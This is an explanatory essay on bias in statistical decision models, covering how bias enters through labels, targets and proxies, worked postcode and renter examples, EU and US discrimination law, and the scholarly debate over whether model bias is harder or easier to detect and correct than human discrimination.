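# Why bias in AI models is harder to explain and mitigate than discrimination by people

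## What bias in a model is and how it gets there

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Such a model is a rule that a computer has derived from records of earlier cases, and it can treat some groups worse than others even when nobody intended that. This is usually called algorithmic bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term for unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal results along lines such as race or gender. The bias can arise at any stage from framing the task to using the system, though researchers have mostly studied the model itself. Model-level bias, a narrower term, is a systematic difference in how a learned model treats groups, visible only across many cases. Scholars disagree about whether it is harder to deal with than discrimination by people, and much of the disagreement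 stems from how a model acquires its rule.

### How a model learns a rule

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that are both called "the algorithm" in everyday talk. The screener takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction, such as the risk of default. The trainer produces the screener from past cases.

People make the most important choices for the trainer. If a police department wants to hire good officers, for example, somebody assembles a table with a row for each past officer and columns for the details on their application form and how they later did on the job. Somebody then chooses which column will measure "good". If they choose arrests, the screener will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests, whereas if they choose rapport with the community, it will favour different applicants.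 Somebody also decides which columns the trainer may use as predictors.

After that, the rule depends mostly on the data. If left-handed and right-handed officers performed equally well in the past, handedness gets no weight. If officers with college degrees performed much better, the degree gets weight. Nobody sets these weights by hand. Finally, the builders test the screener on a hold-out set, records that they kept back during training. This test is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it measures agreement with the recorded outcome. If the records are skewed, the hold-out set usually has the same skew, so a biased screener passes.

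(Large language models, which generate text, learn from writing and not from a tidy table, but they too acquire their behaviour by fitting patterns in examples.)

### The routes by which bias enters

Much of the literature on how bias gets into models builds on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data. The simplest case is a model that learns from prejudiced decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program to sort applications, using admission files from years when people had done the sorting. The school was St George's in London. According to a 1988 medical journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, two senior lecturers reported in December 1986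 that the program put women and people with non-European-sounding names at a disadvantage. Its developer had hoped to remove inconsistencies between admissions staff, and the program did apply the earlier selectors' preferences consistently. The recorded outcome a model learns from is called its label, and here the label was whether staff had chosen an applicant, not whether the applicant had become a good doctor.

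A model can also disadvantage a group because the records contain too little data about it. Developers typically train a model to find the rule with the smallest average error. A group that supplies 3% of the rows has only a 3% weight in that average, so a rule that fits the majority well and the minority badly can still have the smallest error overall. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a submission to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of a firm whose few excellent older employees have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones. The model learns to value the common credentials and undervalue the rest.

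A representative sample does not fix this, because a small group is still small in a representative sample. Including equal numbers from each group does not always help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes research that traced some of the weaker performance of facial recognition on women to training photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, and the systems had come to rely on make-up as a sign of being female, which was less reliable for everyone else. Records can also over-represent a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if police stop people from one neighbourhood more often, they will record more crime there even if the true rate is average, and a model that learns from those records will rate the residents as riskier.

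A badly chosen target can bias a model in a way that more data of the same kind cannot fix. Suppose an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and train delays will make them late more often, and the model will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the best-known real case, a widely used commercial program that selected patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because access to care was unequal, health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised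 the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes this case as a mismatch between the target and its stand-in, not as model bias in the conventional sense, because the model would have passed a standard validity check. That account is fair but incomplete. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, defines bias as a systematic deviation from a true state. Under that definition, the model can be described as unbiased about cost but biased about need. The comparison with need is the one that matters to the patients who missed out, because they needed care.

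A model can score groups differently even when its data is accurate. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than White Americans, partly as a result of past discrimination, so a lender's model that learns from accurate records will on average score them lower. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies such cases as historical bias, in which a relevant variable depends on a sensitive trait although in principle it should not. Because this definition depends on a judgment about what should be the case, someone who regards the recorded differences as legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes will find no bias in the same data, and no statistical test can settle the disagreement.

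### The postcode example

The remaining way bias gets into a model is through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) gives residential area as a proxy for ethnicity.

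A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the north of the city and 20% in the south. In group B, 20% live in the north and 80% in the south. The lender uses a model that is not given an applicant's group. It approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, whichever group they belong to.

| Group | Northern applicants | Approved | Southern applicants | Approved | Overall approval |
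|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 560 | 200 | 80 | 64% |
| B | 200 | 140 | 800 | 320 | 46% |

The gap of 18 percentage points is the product of two differences: (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18. The first difference, 0.6, measures how segregated the groups are, and the second, 0.3, measures how differently the model treats the two areas. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap.

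Suppose a rejected applicant from the south who belongs to B asks for the reason. The answer is the postcode, along with whatever else (income, say) separates the successful southerners from the rest. A southern member of A with an identical file would get the same answer. If the model approved southerners at the northern rate, 300 more of them would get loans, 240 from B and 60 from A, but nothing in the 240 files would mark those applicants as victims of a bias against B. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call automated discrimination "more abstract and unintuitive" than the traditional kind. In this example, the bias is abstract in the sense that it is a property of the rule over many cases, and no single case can show it.

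If a manager turns down a member of B out of dislike for members of B, that one decision is discrimination in itself. The manager would have accepted the same person as a member of A, and a careless remark or the better treatment of a colleague may reveal the motive. By contrast, changing only the applicant's group does not change the output of the lender's model. The output changes only if the applicant is also moved to an area where members of A tend to live.

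A person or a model can disadvantage people in either of these two ways. A manager who sorted applications by postcode, without considering group, would produce the same 64% and 46%, and a model with group among its inputs could do what the prejudiced manager does.

Scholars disagree about whether the postcode counts as a proxy in a stricter sense with legal implications. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) applies the term "proxy discrimination" when a neutral practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group, and stresses that the firm may know only that the practice works. A narrower account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, requires that the input predict the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Postcodes usually wouldn't count under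 this account, since they also track income and wealth. A third account considers why the correlation exists, so the postcode is a proxy if past housing discrimination put group B in the south.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law makes a distinction similar to the one between the prejudiced manager and the postcode model. As Wachter and colleagues set it out, direct discrimination is adverse treatment based on a protected characteristic, while indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. The manager discriminates directly. The postcode model resembles Lufthansa's policy of hiring only pilots taller than 1.65 metres, which came before Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2016. The height requirement is a neutral criterion, but it excludes more women than men.

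The law protects different characteristics in different settings. The EU's directives forbid discrimination by race or ethnic origin in employment, education, welfare and the supply of goods and services, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. The lender may therefore have to defend the loan decision under the directives if A and B are ethnic groups, but not if they are religious groups, though many member states' own laws go further.

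US law has a rough counterpart in disparate treatment and disparate impact. The ban on disparate treatment, Kleinberg and colleagues explain, also covers a neutral-looking rule adopted because of its effect on a group, and it forbids employers to penalise women even because of convincing statistics about, for example, how often women leave the workforce. Under disparate impact, a practice that falls disproportionately on a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it by business necessity. Ferrer and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that American agencies use for hiring, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's can serve as initial evidence of adverse impact. If the 2,000 loan applicants were applying for jobs instead, the model would fall below that threshold, since 46 is about 72% of 64.

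The employer could still justify the rule, so finding bias is not the same as finding discrimination. A hiring model that favours young applicants is statistically biased towards them, but on Ferrer and colleagues' account, whether it discriminates depends on whether the job justifies the preference. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) traces misunderstandings between computer scientists and lawyers to uncertainty about how far the two ideas overlap.

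### Detection, attribution and mitigation

Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that discrimination by data mining is "almost always an emergent property" of the process, and that its source can therefore be unusually hard to identify, explain to a court and remedy. These difficulties turn out to be separate when one tries to deal with the postcode model.

Detection means finding that groups fare differently. Anyone who knows the group and outcome of each of the 2,000 applicants can do this by comparing the groups' rejection rates, without examining the model. Orwat's *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's anti-discrimination agency, points to many examples in which data on outcomes were enough. An applicant who knows only that they were rejected doesn't have this data.

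Attribution means finding what causes the difference, which the table doesn't show. Perhaps loan officers used to refuse southerners out of prejudice and the model reproduces their refusals. Perhaps the lender had few southern customers and so a poor basis for judging new ones. Perhaps it chose profit per loan as the model's target, and southerners ask for small loans. Or perhaps southerners defaulted more often because they are poorer. Any of these could have produced the 64% and 46% in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues regard attribution as the fundamental challenge in regulating discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that an experiment can measure disparate impact without establishing its cause, which legal arguments need.

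Mitigation means reducing the difference. The lender has no group column to delete, but deleting the postcode might help. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv, a company whose software predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was among its best predictors but dropped it because the firm knew it could track race in segregated cities. However, Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that withholding information about protected categories rarely protects the groups concerned, because other inputs act as proxies. Even after a lender deletes the postcode, the school an applicant attended may reveal the neighbourhood. If the fault lies in old, prejudiced labels, the lender needs different labels. Later engineering may also undo a repair, for instance when a company makes the model cheaper to run by removing weights (pruning), storing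 its numbers with fewer bits (quantization) or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation).

A model's bias could therefore be easy to detect, hard to attribute and only partly fixable, while a manager's prejudice might differ in each of these respects. Wachter and colleagues argue that discrimination by a model is harder to detect and prove than discrimination by people, because the signals that used to alert victims are missing. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it can be easier to prove and correct, provided the law requires builders to keep their data and models available for inspection, because outsiders can then run experiments on a model that they cannot run on a mind. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) rejects the comparison, arguing that people and technology produce unfair results together and that the bias belongs to the whole system they form.

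## The case that model bias is harder to notice, explain and prove

Under EU law, Wachter and colleagues explain, a person who claims discrimination must first make a prima facie case. This means showing that a particular harm has occurred or is likely to occur, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with what happens to others in a similar situation. Only then does the burden of proof shift to the employer or lender, who must justify the rule or otherwise refute the claim. If models make the decisions, many people may never get this far because they won't know they have a claim.

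*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that a firm can break the ban on indirect discrimination without meaning to discriminate. Someone who sues over a model therefore does not have to find a prejudiced person behind it. Prejudice still affects how hard discrimination is to prove, because it tends to leave evidence.

### Signals and comparators

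People discriminate out of hostility, stereotypes or the habits of their organisation, and any of these can alert the victim. For example, a woman who hears a manager joke about maternity leave has a reason to check who gets promoted, and she can check because she works alongside the others. Wachter and colleagues give two everyday examples of such comparisons, seeing colleagues get hired or promoted and comparing prices in supermarkets. These comparisons can make someone suspicious. They can also supply the comparators a claimant needs for the last part of the legal test, who are people in a similar situation whom the firm treated better.

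Both are scarcer when a model decides what each person sees. A customer who gets a price on a screen doesn't know what price the next customer got, and a job-seeker who never receives an advert doesn't know that there was one. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, examined how people are grouped by their assumed interests instead of solely by their personal traits. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives an example from that work. Someone with many LGBTQ+ friends on Facebook may not realise that an advertiser can infer a sexual orientation from those friendships and withhold an offer because of it. If the inference is wrong, the person still misses the offer and has even less reason to suspect why.

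Prejudice that people would notice in an office can go unnoticed when a model learns it from training data. Wachter and colleagues mention a firm that promotes only people who play football. Employees would probably notice the pattern after a few promotions. A model trained on the firm's records could keep the preference as a weight on some input, and an applicant at another branch would see only a rejection. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect people to notice discrimination less often, though they see no reason to expect less of it.

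### Proxies and groups that nobody would think to check

Even when someone suspects a model of bias and investigates, the bias may be hard to recognise. Judges and regulators have mostly dealt with practices that looked discriminatory on their face, and they have learned to recognise familiar patterns that a model need not follow. Firms value models for finding connections between people that nobody would have guessed, and some of those connections will be equally unexpected proxies for sex or ethnicity.

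Removing the obvious proxies can make this worse. Prince and Schwarcz argue that the model will then find less intuitive ones. Something similar happens when people choose the inputs. After criticism, Facebook stopped advertisers from using attributes such as "ethnic affinity" to target adverts for housing, jobs or financial services. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* found this far from sufficient, and argued that discrimination should be measured by which people an advert targets, not by which attributes the advertiser used to select them.

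The people whom a model disadvantages may also have no protected characteristic in common. For example, a lender's model might turn down people who fill in the form late at night on an old phone. These applicants don't know that they are a group, and they have no association to complain on their behalf. Discrimination law will usually not help them unless they overlap enough with a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. Zuiderveen Borgesius also identifies this gap and notes that some people would call such sorting discriminatory, even though most statutes don't cover it. Wachter and colleagues think that legislators may have to reconsider which groups the law covers.

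### The height rule and the online profile

Wachter and colleagues take their simplest example from Wachter's advertising article, which adapted the case of Lufthansa's height rule for pilots. In the example, an employer hires only people taller than 1.80 metres. Everyone knows the rule, so a woman it excludes can use ordinary height statistics to show that it excludes far more women than men.

When an online platform assigns the same woman to a profile, she lacks the evidence that made the height case easy. She doesn't know which attributes define the profile or whether they correlate with sex. She also doesn't know who else is in it, which other profiles exist or how the platform treats the people in them.

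A rejected applicant may not even know which kind of claim to prepare. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, imagines four employers who each train a model to screen applicants. The first wants to avoid hiring women and includes gender as an input. The second has the same aim but uses features that predict performance only because they correlate with gender. The third and fourth build the same two models without that aim and without realising what will happen. Thomsen uses these cases to argue that intention is a poor way to separate direct from indirect discrimination. But all four employers could send the applicant the same letter, and without access to the model she can't tell whether it uses gender or something correlated with it. That difference matters in court. Under EU law, as Wachter and colleagues explain, a claimant can prove direct discrimination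 in an individual case by pointing to a protected characteristic in the rule, whereas indirect discrimination requires a comparison between groups.

### Taking a system apart

Unlike the difficulties so far, which come from a lack of information, Wachter and colleagues raise one that would trouble even a well-informed judge. Their example is a case about government housing in Hungary. The housing system was complex, but it consisted of separate policies, so the decision-makers could ask whether each one satisfied discrimination law. (Wachter and colleagues credit judges with this, although the decision they cite came from Hungary's Equal Treatment Authority.) Examining the policies separately let the decision-makers apply common sense to each. It also strengthened the statistics, since the choice of statistical test matters less for an isolated policy than for a complex system.

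A complex model may have no such parts. For example, a hypothetical lender's model considers two facts about each applicant: whether they rent their home and whether they moved in the past year. It rejects applicants only if both are true.

| Share of each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent their home | 50% | 50% |
| Moved in the past year | 50% | 50% |
| Both, and so rejected | 10% | 40% |

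A judge who examined the two inputs as separate housing policies would clear both, because a rule against renters would exclude half of each group, and so would a rule against recent movers. The disadvantage to B comes entirely from the combination of renting and having moved recently, which is four times as common in B as in A.

With two inputs, the judge would soon think to check the combination. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and a large model may combine all 100 in a single score, so the effect of renting depends on everything else in the file. The model then has no policy on renting, and it makes little sense to ask whether such a policy is lawful.

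### Kinds of opacity

Several works from 2016 anticipated parts of this argument. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which Wachter and colleagues cite, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons a system can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret to protect a business or avoid scrutiny. Most people can't read code, so a system can remain opaque to them even after its owner publishes it. And some machine-learning systems are opaque even to specialists who have the code, because the way they combine many inputs does not resemble human reasoning. One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. A person might explain how to recognise an 8 by pointing to its two loops, but the network does not divide the task into steps that people would find natural.

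*The Ethics of Algorithms*, a survey by Brent Mittelstadt, Wachter and colleagues, listed six concerns about algorithms. They included inscrutable evidence, where people cannot see how the data led to the conclusion, and traceability, the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who is responsible for it. Data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it, so Barocas and Selbst concluded that eliminating prejudice would not be enough and that the law would have to re-examine what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

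Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law has relied on people's intuition to identify discrimination and start cases, and that automated systems make this intuition useless.

In *Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Bert Heinrichs rejects the general claim that automated decisions make discrimination worse, and thinks that algorithms may even help to reveal hidden forms of it. Heinrichs worries instead that opacity endangers moral deliberation. People reach a common understanding of what should count as discrimination by arguing about it, and opaque decisions give them less to argue about. Once an airline has announced a height rule, for instance, pilots, unions and courts can debate whether flying a plane really requires that height. It is hard to have the same debate about an algorithmic profile that nobody has seen, and publishing the profile might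 not help if it turned out to be a formula with 100 inputs.

### What disclosure would cure

Burrell's distinctions help test the argument, because some of its steps depend on secrecy and others on the rule the model has learned. Disclosure could remove the difficulties that come from secrecy but might do little about those that come from the learned rule.

The height example compares a known rule with an unknown one, so the contrast depends almost entirely on secrecy. If an airline secretly rejected shorter applicants, they would know as little about the rule as a website's users know about their profiles. A platform could also publish its profiles, by choice or because the law required it. The example describes how online firms tend to operate well, but it doesn't show that a learned rule is harder to challenge than a human one when both are public or both are secret.

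The loss of comparators is also mostly due to secrecy, but whether disclosure helps depends on what the firm discloses. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that even customers who knew that an AI system, not a bank employee, had made a decision would struggle to discover whether it was discriminatory. Publishing the rule is enough for a height requirement, because everyone knows that men are taller on average, but not for a formula whose inputs have no familiar link to sex or ethnicity. For such a formula, a table of outcomes by group would help, like the approval rates of 64% and 46% in the postcode example. Wachter and colleagues propose standard summary statistics for this purpose, based on a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone with the data and the model can examine the model more effectively than they could question an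 employer.

Wachter and colleagues note that firms may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property or to avoid being sued, so a claimant may be unable to use a remedy that exists in principle. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns what the law lets firms keep secret, and it also applies to an employer who won't release its hiring records.

Counterintuitive proxies are part of the rule a model learns, and disclosure helps less with them. A complete list of inputs and weights would not reveal that filling in a form at night correlates with ethnicity. A table of outcomes by ethnic group would still show the disparity, however strange the proxy. Such proxies therefore hinder explaining a disparity more than detecting it.

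Disclosure helps least with non-decomposability, which would trouble even a judge who had every line of code. But a claimant can still show that a non-decomposable model treats groups differently. In the example of the renters and movers, comparing the groups' overall rejection rates gives 10% and 40%, and the same comparison would work with any number of inputs. A court could then treat the whole model as the practice in dispute. In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act expressly permits this if the claimant demonstrates that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. However, the claimant still can't say which part of the model does the harm, and so can't easily show that this part adds nothing to the prediction. This makes it harder to answer an employer who defends the whole model as a good predictor.

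The Hungarian example also compares a model with a set of written policies, but many human decisions don't follow written policies. A manager who turns someone down because they "weren't quite right" hasn't given the court separate components to examine either. Wachter and colleagues don't compare the model with such a manager here, though that would be a better way to judge whether models are harder to explain than people.

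A table of outcomes by sex and ethnicity would not reveal bias against an unlisted group, such as people who fill in forms at night. Finding such groups would mean searching for them, but 20 yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations, some of which would show large gaps by chance. Even if a search succeeded, the law would usually offer no remedy. A manager can also lawfully dislike a trait that no statute mentions, but this gap in the law matters more with models because they can sort people consistently, and on a large scale, by traits that no manager would notice.

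### How much of this anyone has measured

Wachter and colleagues make a legal and conceptual argument. They cite Wachter's own article on advertising to support the claim that victims may never realise they are at a disadvantage. For the claim that automated discrimination is subtler than the traditional kind, they cite the same article, the 2016 survey of algorithm ethics and one other analysis of automated decisions. Such citations are normal in legal scholarship, but whether victims notice bias less often when a model decides is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers would need a set of human decisions and a set of automated ones, all known to be biased, and a count of how many of the people affected had suspected anything. Wachter and colleagues offer no such count. The number of complaints can't replace it, because there would be few complaints if models were fair and also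 if their bias were perfectly hidden.

Noticing discrimination by people also takes evidence. An employee who hears the manager's jokes and sees who gets promoted is much better placed to notice it than an outside applicant who receives a form letter, even if a person wrote the letter. The contrast with models is probably sharpest inside workplaces and shops, where people can watch each other, and weaker in recruitment and lending, where they mostly couldn't even before models arrived.

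Carnegie Mellon's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising* describes one of the few measurements relevant to adverts that people never see. The researchers simulated male and female web users and found that adverts promising highly paid jobs went much more often to the men. Real women would have had no way of noticing, which supports Wachter and colleagues, but the researchers detected the skew without any access to Google's system. They could not establish its cause. The president of the Barrett Group, the firm behind the adverts, was also unsure of the cause. He suggested that some of the firm's preferences might have pushed Google's algorithms towards men, since it generally looked for people with executive experience who were over 45 and earned more than $100,000 a year.

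## The case that model bias is easier to find and fix

Kleinberg and colleagues expect discrimination by a model to be easier to prove than discrimination by a person, as long as firms have to keep the necessary records. They accept that learned models are opaque, which Wachter and colleagues treat as a reason to expect trouble in court. Kleinberg and colleagues write that nobody can tell what such a model will do by reading its code, however skilled the reader, because the only way to know what a program will do is to run it. But investigators can run a model as often as they like, vary the inputs, record the outputs and inspect the data it learned from.

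### Questioning a manager and running a model

They imagine a lawsuit against a real estate company that has hired few women. The plaintiff has more schooling than the men who got the jobs. The company replies that the men had more work experience, which it values more than schooling, and the plaintiff's lawyers suspect that it came up with this reason afterwards. The managers relied on their overall sense of who would be the best worker, so the lawyers have no written formula to check.

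Lawyers can question hiring managers in court, but managers may lie, and even honest ones may not know why they chose as they did. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The subjects denied that the other people had affected them, however the experimenters asked. Hiring statistics may not settle whether a firm discriminated either. If it has filled ten posts in five years and twenty qualifications might plausibly matter, nobody can tell whether it passed over women who were as well qualified as the men.

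In another version of the story, the company used a model. The lawyers ask for the data, the screener that rated the applicants, and the trainer that produced the screener. Their experts simulate how otherwise similar men and women would fare and find no difference in treatment. Then they notice that the trainer's target was sales in an employee's first year, which puts women at a disadvantage. Training a model to predict sales over two years would remove that disadvantage and barely affect the company's total sales, so the company would find it hard to defend the one-year target as a business necessity.

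A real case would rarely be this tidy, but a company that uses a model has at least had to write down its target. In a 2019 conference talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan pointed out that recruiters may misstate their objectives or not know them, whereas nobody can build a model without specifying one.

An outsider who has the trainer and the data can run further checks. One is to train a rival screener on the same data. If the rival predicts the target much better, the firm's builders either did poor work or skewed their screener on purpose. Another is to make up a dataset in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones and run the firm's trainer on it. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, somebody may have hidden a bias in the code. Comparing the firm's inputs with those of similar firms can also help, though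 Kleinberg and colleagues regard an unusual choice as suggestive evidence, not proof.

Changing one trait in a file is less conclusive than it appears from the lawsuit. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that few aspects of a trait such as ethnicity are as easy to test as a name. Experiments of this kind can therefore underestimate discrimination. They were discussing an experiment on health professionals, so the warning applies to people as well. Models are harder to test in one further way, because many of them, like the lender's postcode model, never receive the trait, so there is no entry to change.

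### Dividing a gap into parts

Kleinberg and colleagues want these checks to show what causes a gap between groups, and they list several possibilities. The screening rule may use a protected trait. The target may favour one group, and so may the inputs, for instance if an employer collects rankings of four-year colleges but not of the two-year and for-profit colleges that Black students attend at higher rates. The trainer may have failed to find the best rule. Or the groups may have differed on average before they applied, perhaps because one of them had worse schools.

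An appendix to their article expresses this as a formula. Let Δ stand for the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. Let f be the applicants' true productivity, g the outcome that the builders choose to measure it by, h the rule they would ideally apply to the inputs they have, and t the rule that training actually gives them. Then:

Δt = Δf + (Δg − Δf) + (Δh − Δg) + (Δt − Δh)

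Everything on the right except Δt cancels out, so the formula is true for any numbers. It is useful because each term has a meaning. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100, and men average 10 points more than women.

| Quantity | Men's lead | Points added | Source of the added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 2 | 2 | Differences from before the decision |
| First-year sales (g) | 5 | 3 | Choice of target |
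| Ideal rule for the available inputs (h) | 9 | 4 | Choice of inputs |
| Trained screener (t) | 10 | 1 | Training |

The screening rule has no row of its own because it follows mechanically once people have chosen the target, the inputs and the training procedure. It can use sex only if someone included sex among the inputs. Unrepresentative data and failures to optimise both count as part of training. Some terms can be negative, so a model with no overall gap might contain two biases that offset each other.

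Each part needs a different remedy. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) similarly divides a gap into differences in the true outcome, in how badly the target mismeasures that outcome, and in the model's estimation errors. Better data and a better target can reduce the last two, but reducing a real difference in the outcome would take changes outside the model.

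Writing the formula is much easier than filling in the table. An investigator gets the 10 by running the screener, and the firm's records give first-year sales for the people it hired. But the builders don't know true productivity, and usually the investigator doesn't either. Without it, nobody can say how much of the men's five-point lead in sales comes from the choice of target. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this difficulty about human decisions when they ask how a court should measure a cashier's output. Possible measures include total sales, punctuality, a till that balances and customers who return. Choosing among them is just as hard when a model ranks the cashiers.

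The records may also leave out the information that would reveal the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. If nobody recorded the interviews, the data will understate how well women perform compared with men who have the same qualifications, and a model will learn to rate women lower. Selection can also bias a model in the opposite direction. Rambachan and colleagues imagine judges who apply a stricter standard for releasing Black defendants than white ones. The released Black defendants will then be lower-risk on average, and a model that learns from their records will favour Black defendants. An investigator with the complete dataset might still not know which kind of selection produced it.

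### The records firms would have to keep

The records would have to cover all the components of an algorithm, including its training data, and firms would have to open them to examination and experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. They went further in a February 2019 draft, writing that society needs safeguards against the biases of the people who build algorithms, not against algorithms. In the published article, they say only that safeguards against those people's biases "could play a key role".

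Some systems meet the condition poorly. Search engines and online advertising systems retrain constantly on new data, and their owners may not store enough to reconstruct what the systems were doing at a given moment. Public agencies often buy models from outside firms, which keep the details secret to protect the models' value. Kleinberg and colleagues think new laws could require storage even for search engines, though this might be expensive. They point out that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

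The difficulty with online advertising matters because Wachter and colleagues take some of their main examples from it. Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind a hiring model that a company has stored with its data, so both groups could be right about their own case.

In a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) said that the United States did not yet have the regulation that the argument requires. The country would need rules on storing data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. The claim that model bias is easier to prove therefore applied to models under rules that did not yet exist.

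### The résumé experiment and the health program

Mullainathan's column compares two studies he co-wrote. In the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively Black names and the other half white ones. The résumés with white names drew 50% more callbacks. The work took months because the researchers had to collect adverts every day, fax out résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and wait for callbacks. Their result was an average over many employers, so it did not show that any particular firm had discriminated.

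The later study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the program that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, where a score in the top 3% automatically flagged a patient for extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The program did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate how ill they were.

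To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest-risk.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
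| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group was also sicker but less expensive, a reasonable trade-off for a program meant to help people with complex health needs.

The researchers then contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a new target that combined health with cost and left the rest of the program unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Mullainathan contrasts this with the hiring managers, whose minds nobody can update in the same way, and adds that implicit bias training seems to have a modest effect at best.

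Some repairs to a model have no obvious human counterpart. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that predicts sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without access to gender has to treat ratings the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's sales. A model with access to gender can learn to ignore the ratings for women and use them for men. In a simulation of college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues held the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. A model without access to race admitted a class that was 7% Black, while one with access admitted a class that was 19% Black. The researchers acknowledge that American courts would be very uncomfortable with using race in this way, so the most effective repair may not be lawful.

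A biased model can also reveal bias in the people it learned from. According to news reports, Amazon dropped a résumé-screening tool that turned out to be sexist. Mullainathan, relying only on those reports, believed the tool predicted what human recruiters would do with a résumé. If so, dropping the tool left the sexist hiring process in place and removed a useful sign of its bias.

### How far the health example goes

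Much of the advantage that Mullainathan attributes to algorithms comes from researchers having inside access. The researchers who studied the health program had its inputs, its predictions, its target and the patients' later medical records, whereas the résumé researchers could only write to employers and wait for replies. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* notes that such access is rare, and that people who study a system from outside can usually document a disparity but struggle to explain it. The Carnegie Mellon study of Google's job adverts, which used simulated web users and had no inside access, was much more like the résumé experiment.

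Access would help less with studying people, though. An employer could let researchers mix test résumés in with real ones, but a recruiter can't judge the same résumé first as Brendan's and then as Jamal's without remembering it, so researchers would still have to compare averages over many decisions. A saved screening model retains nothing from the previous run, so researchers can compare its outputs for the same applicant under each name.

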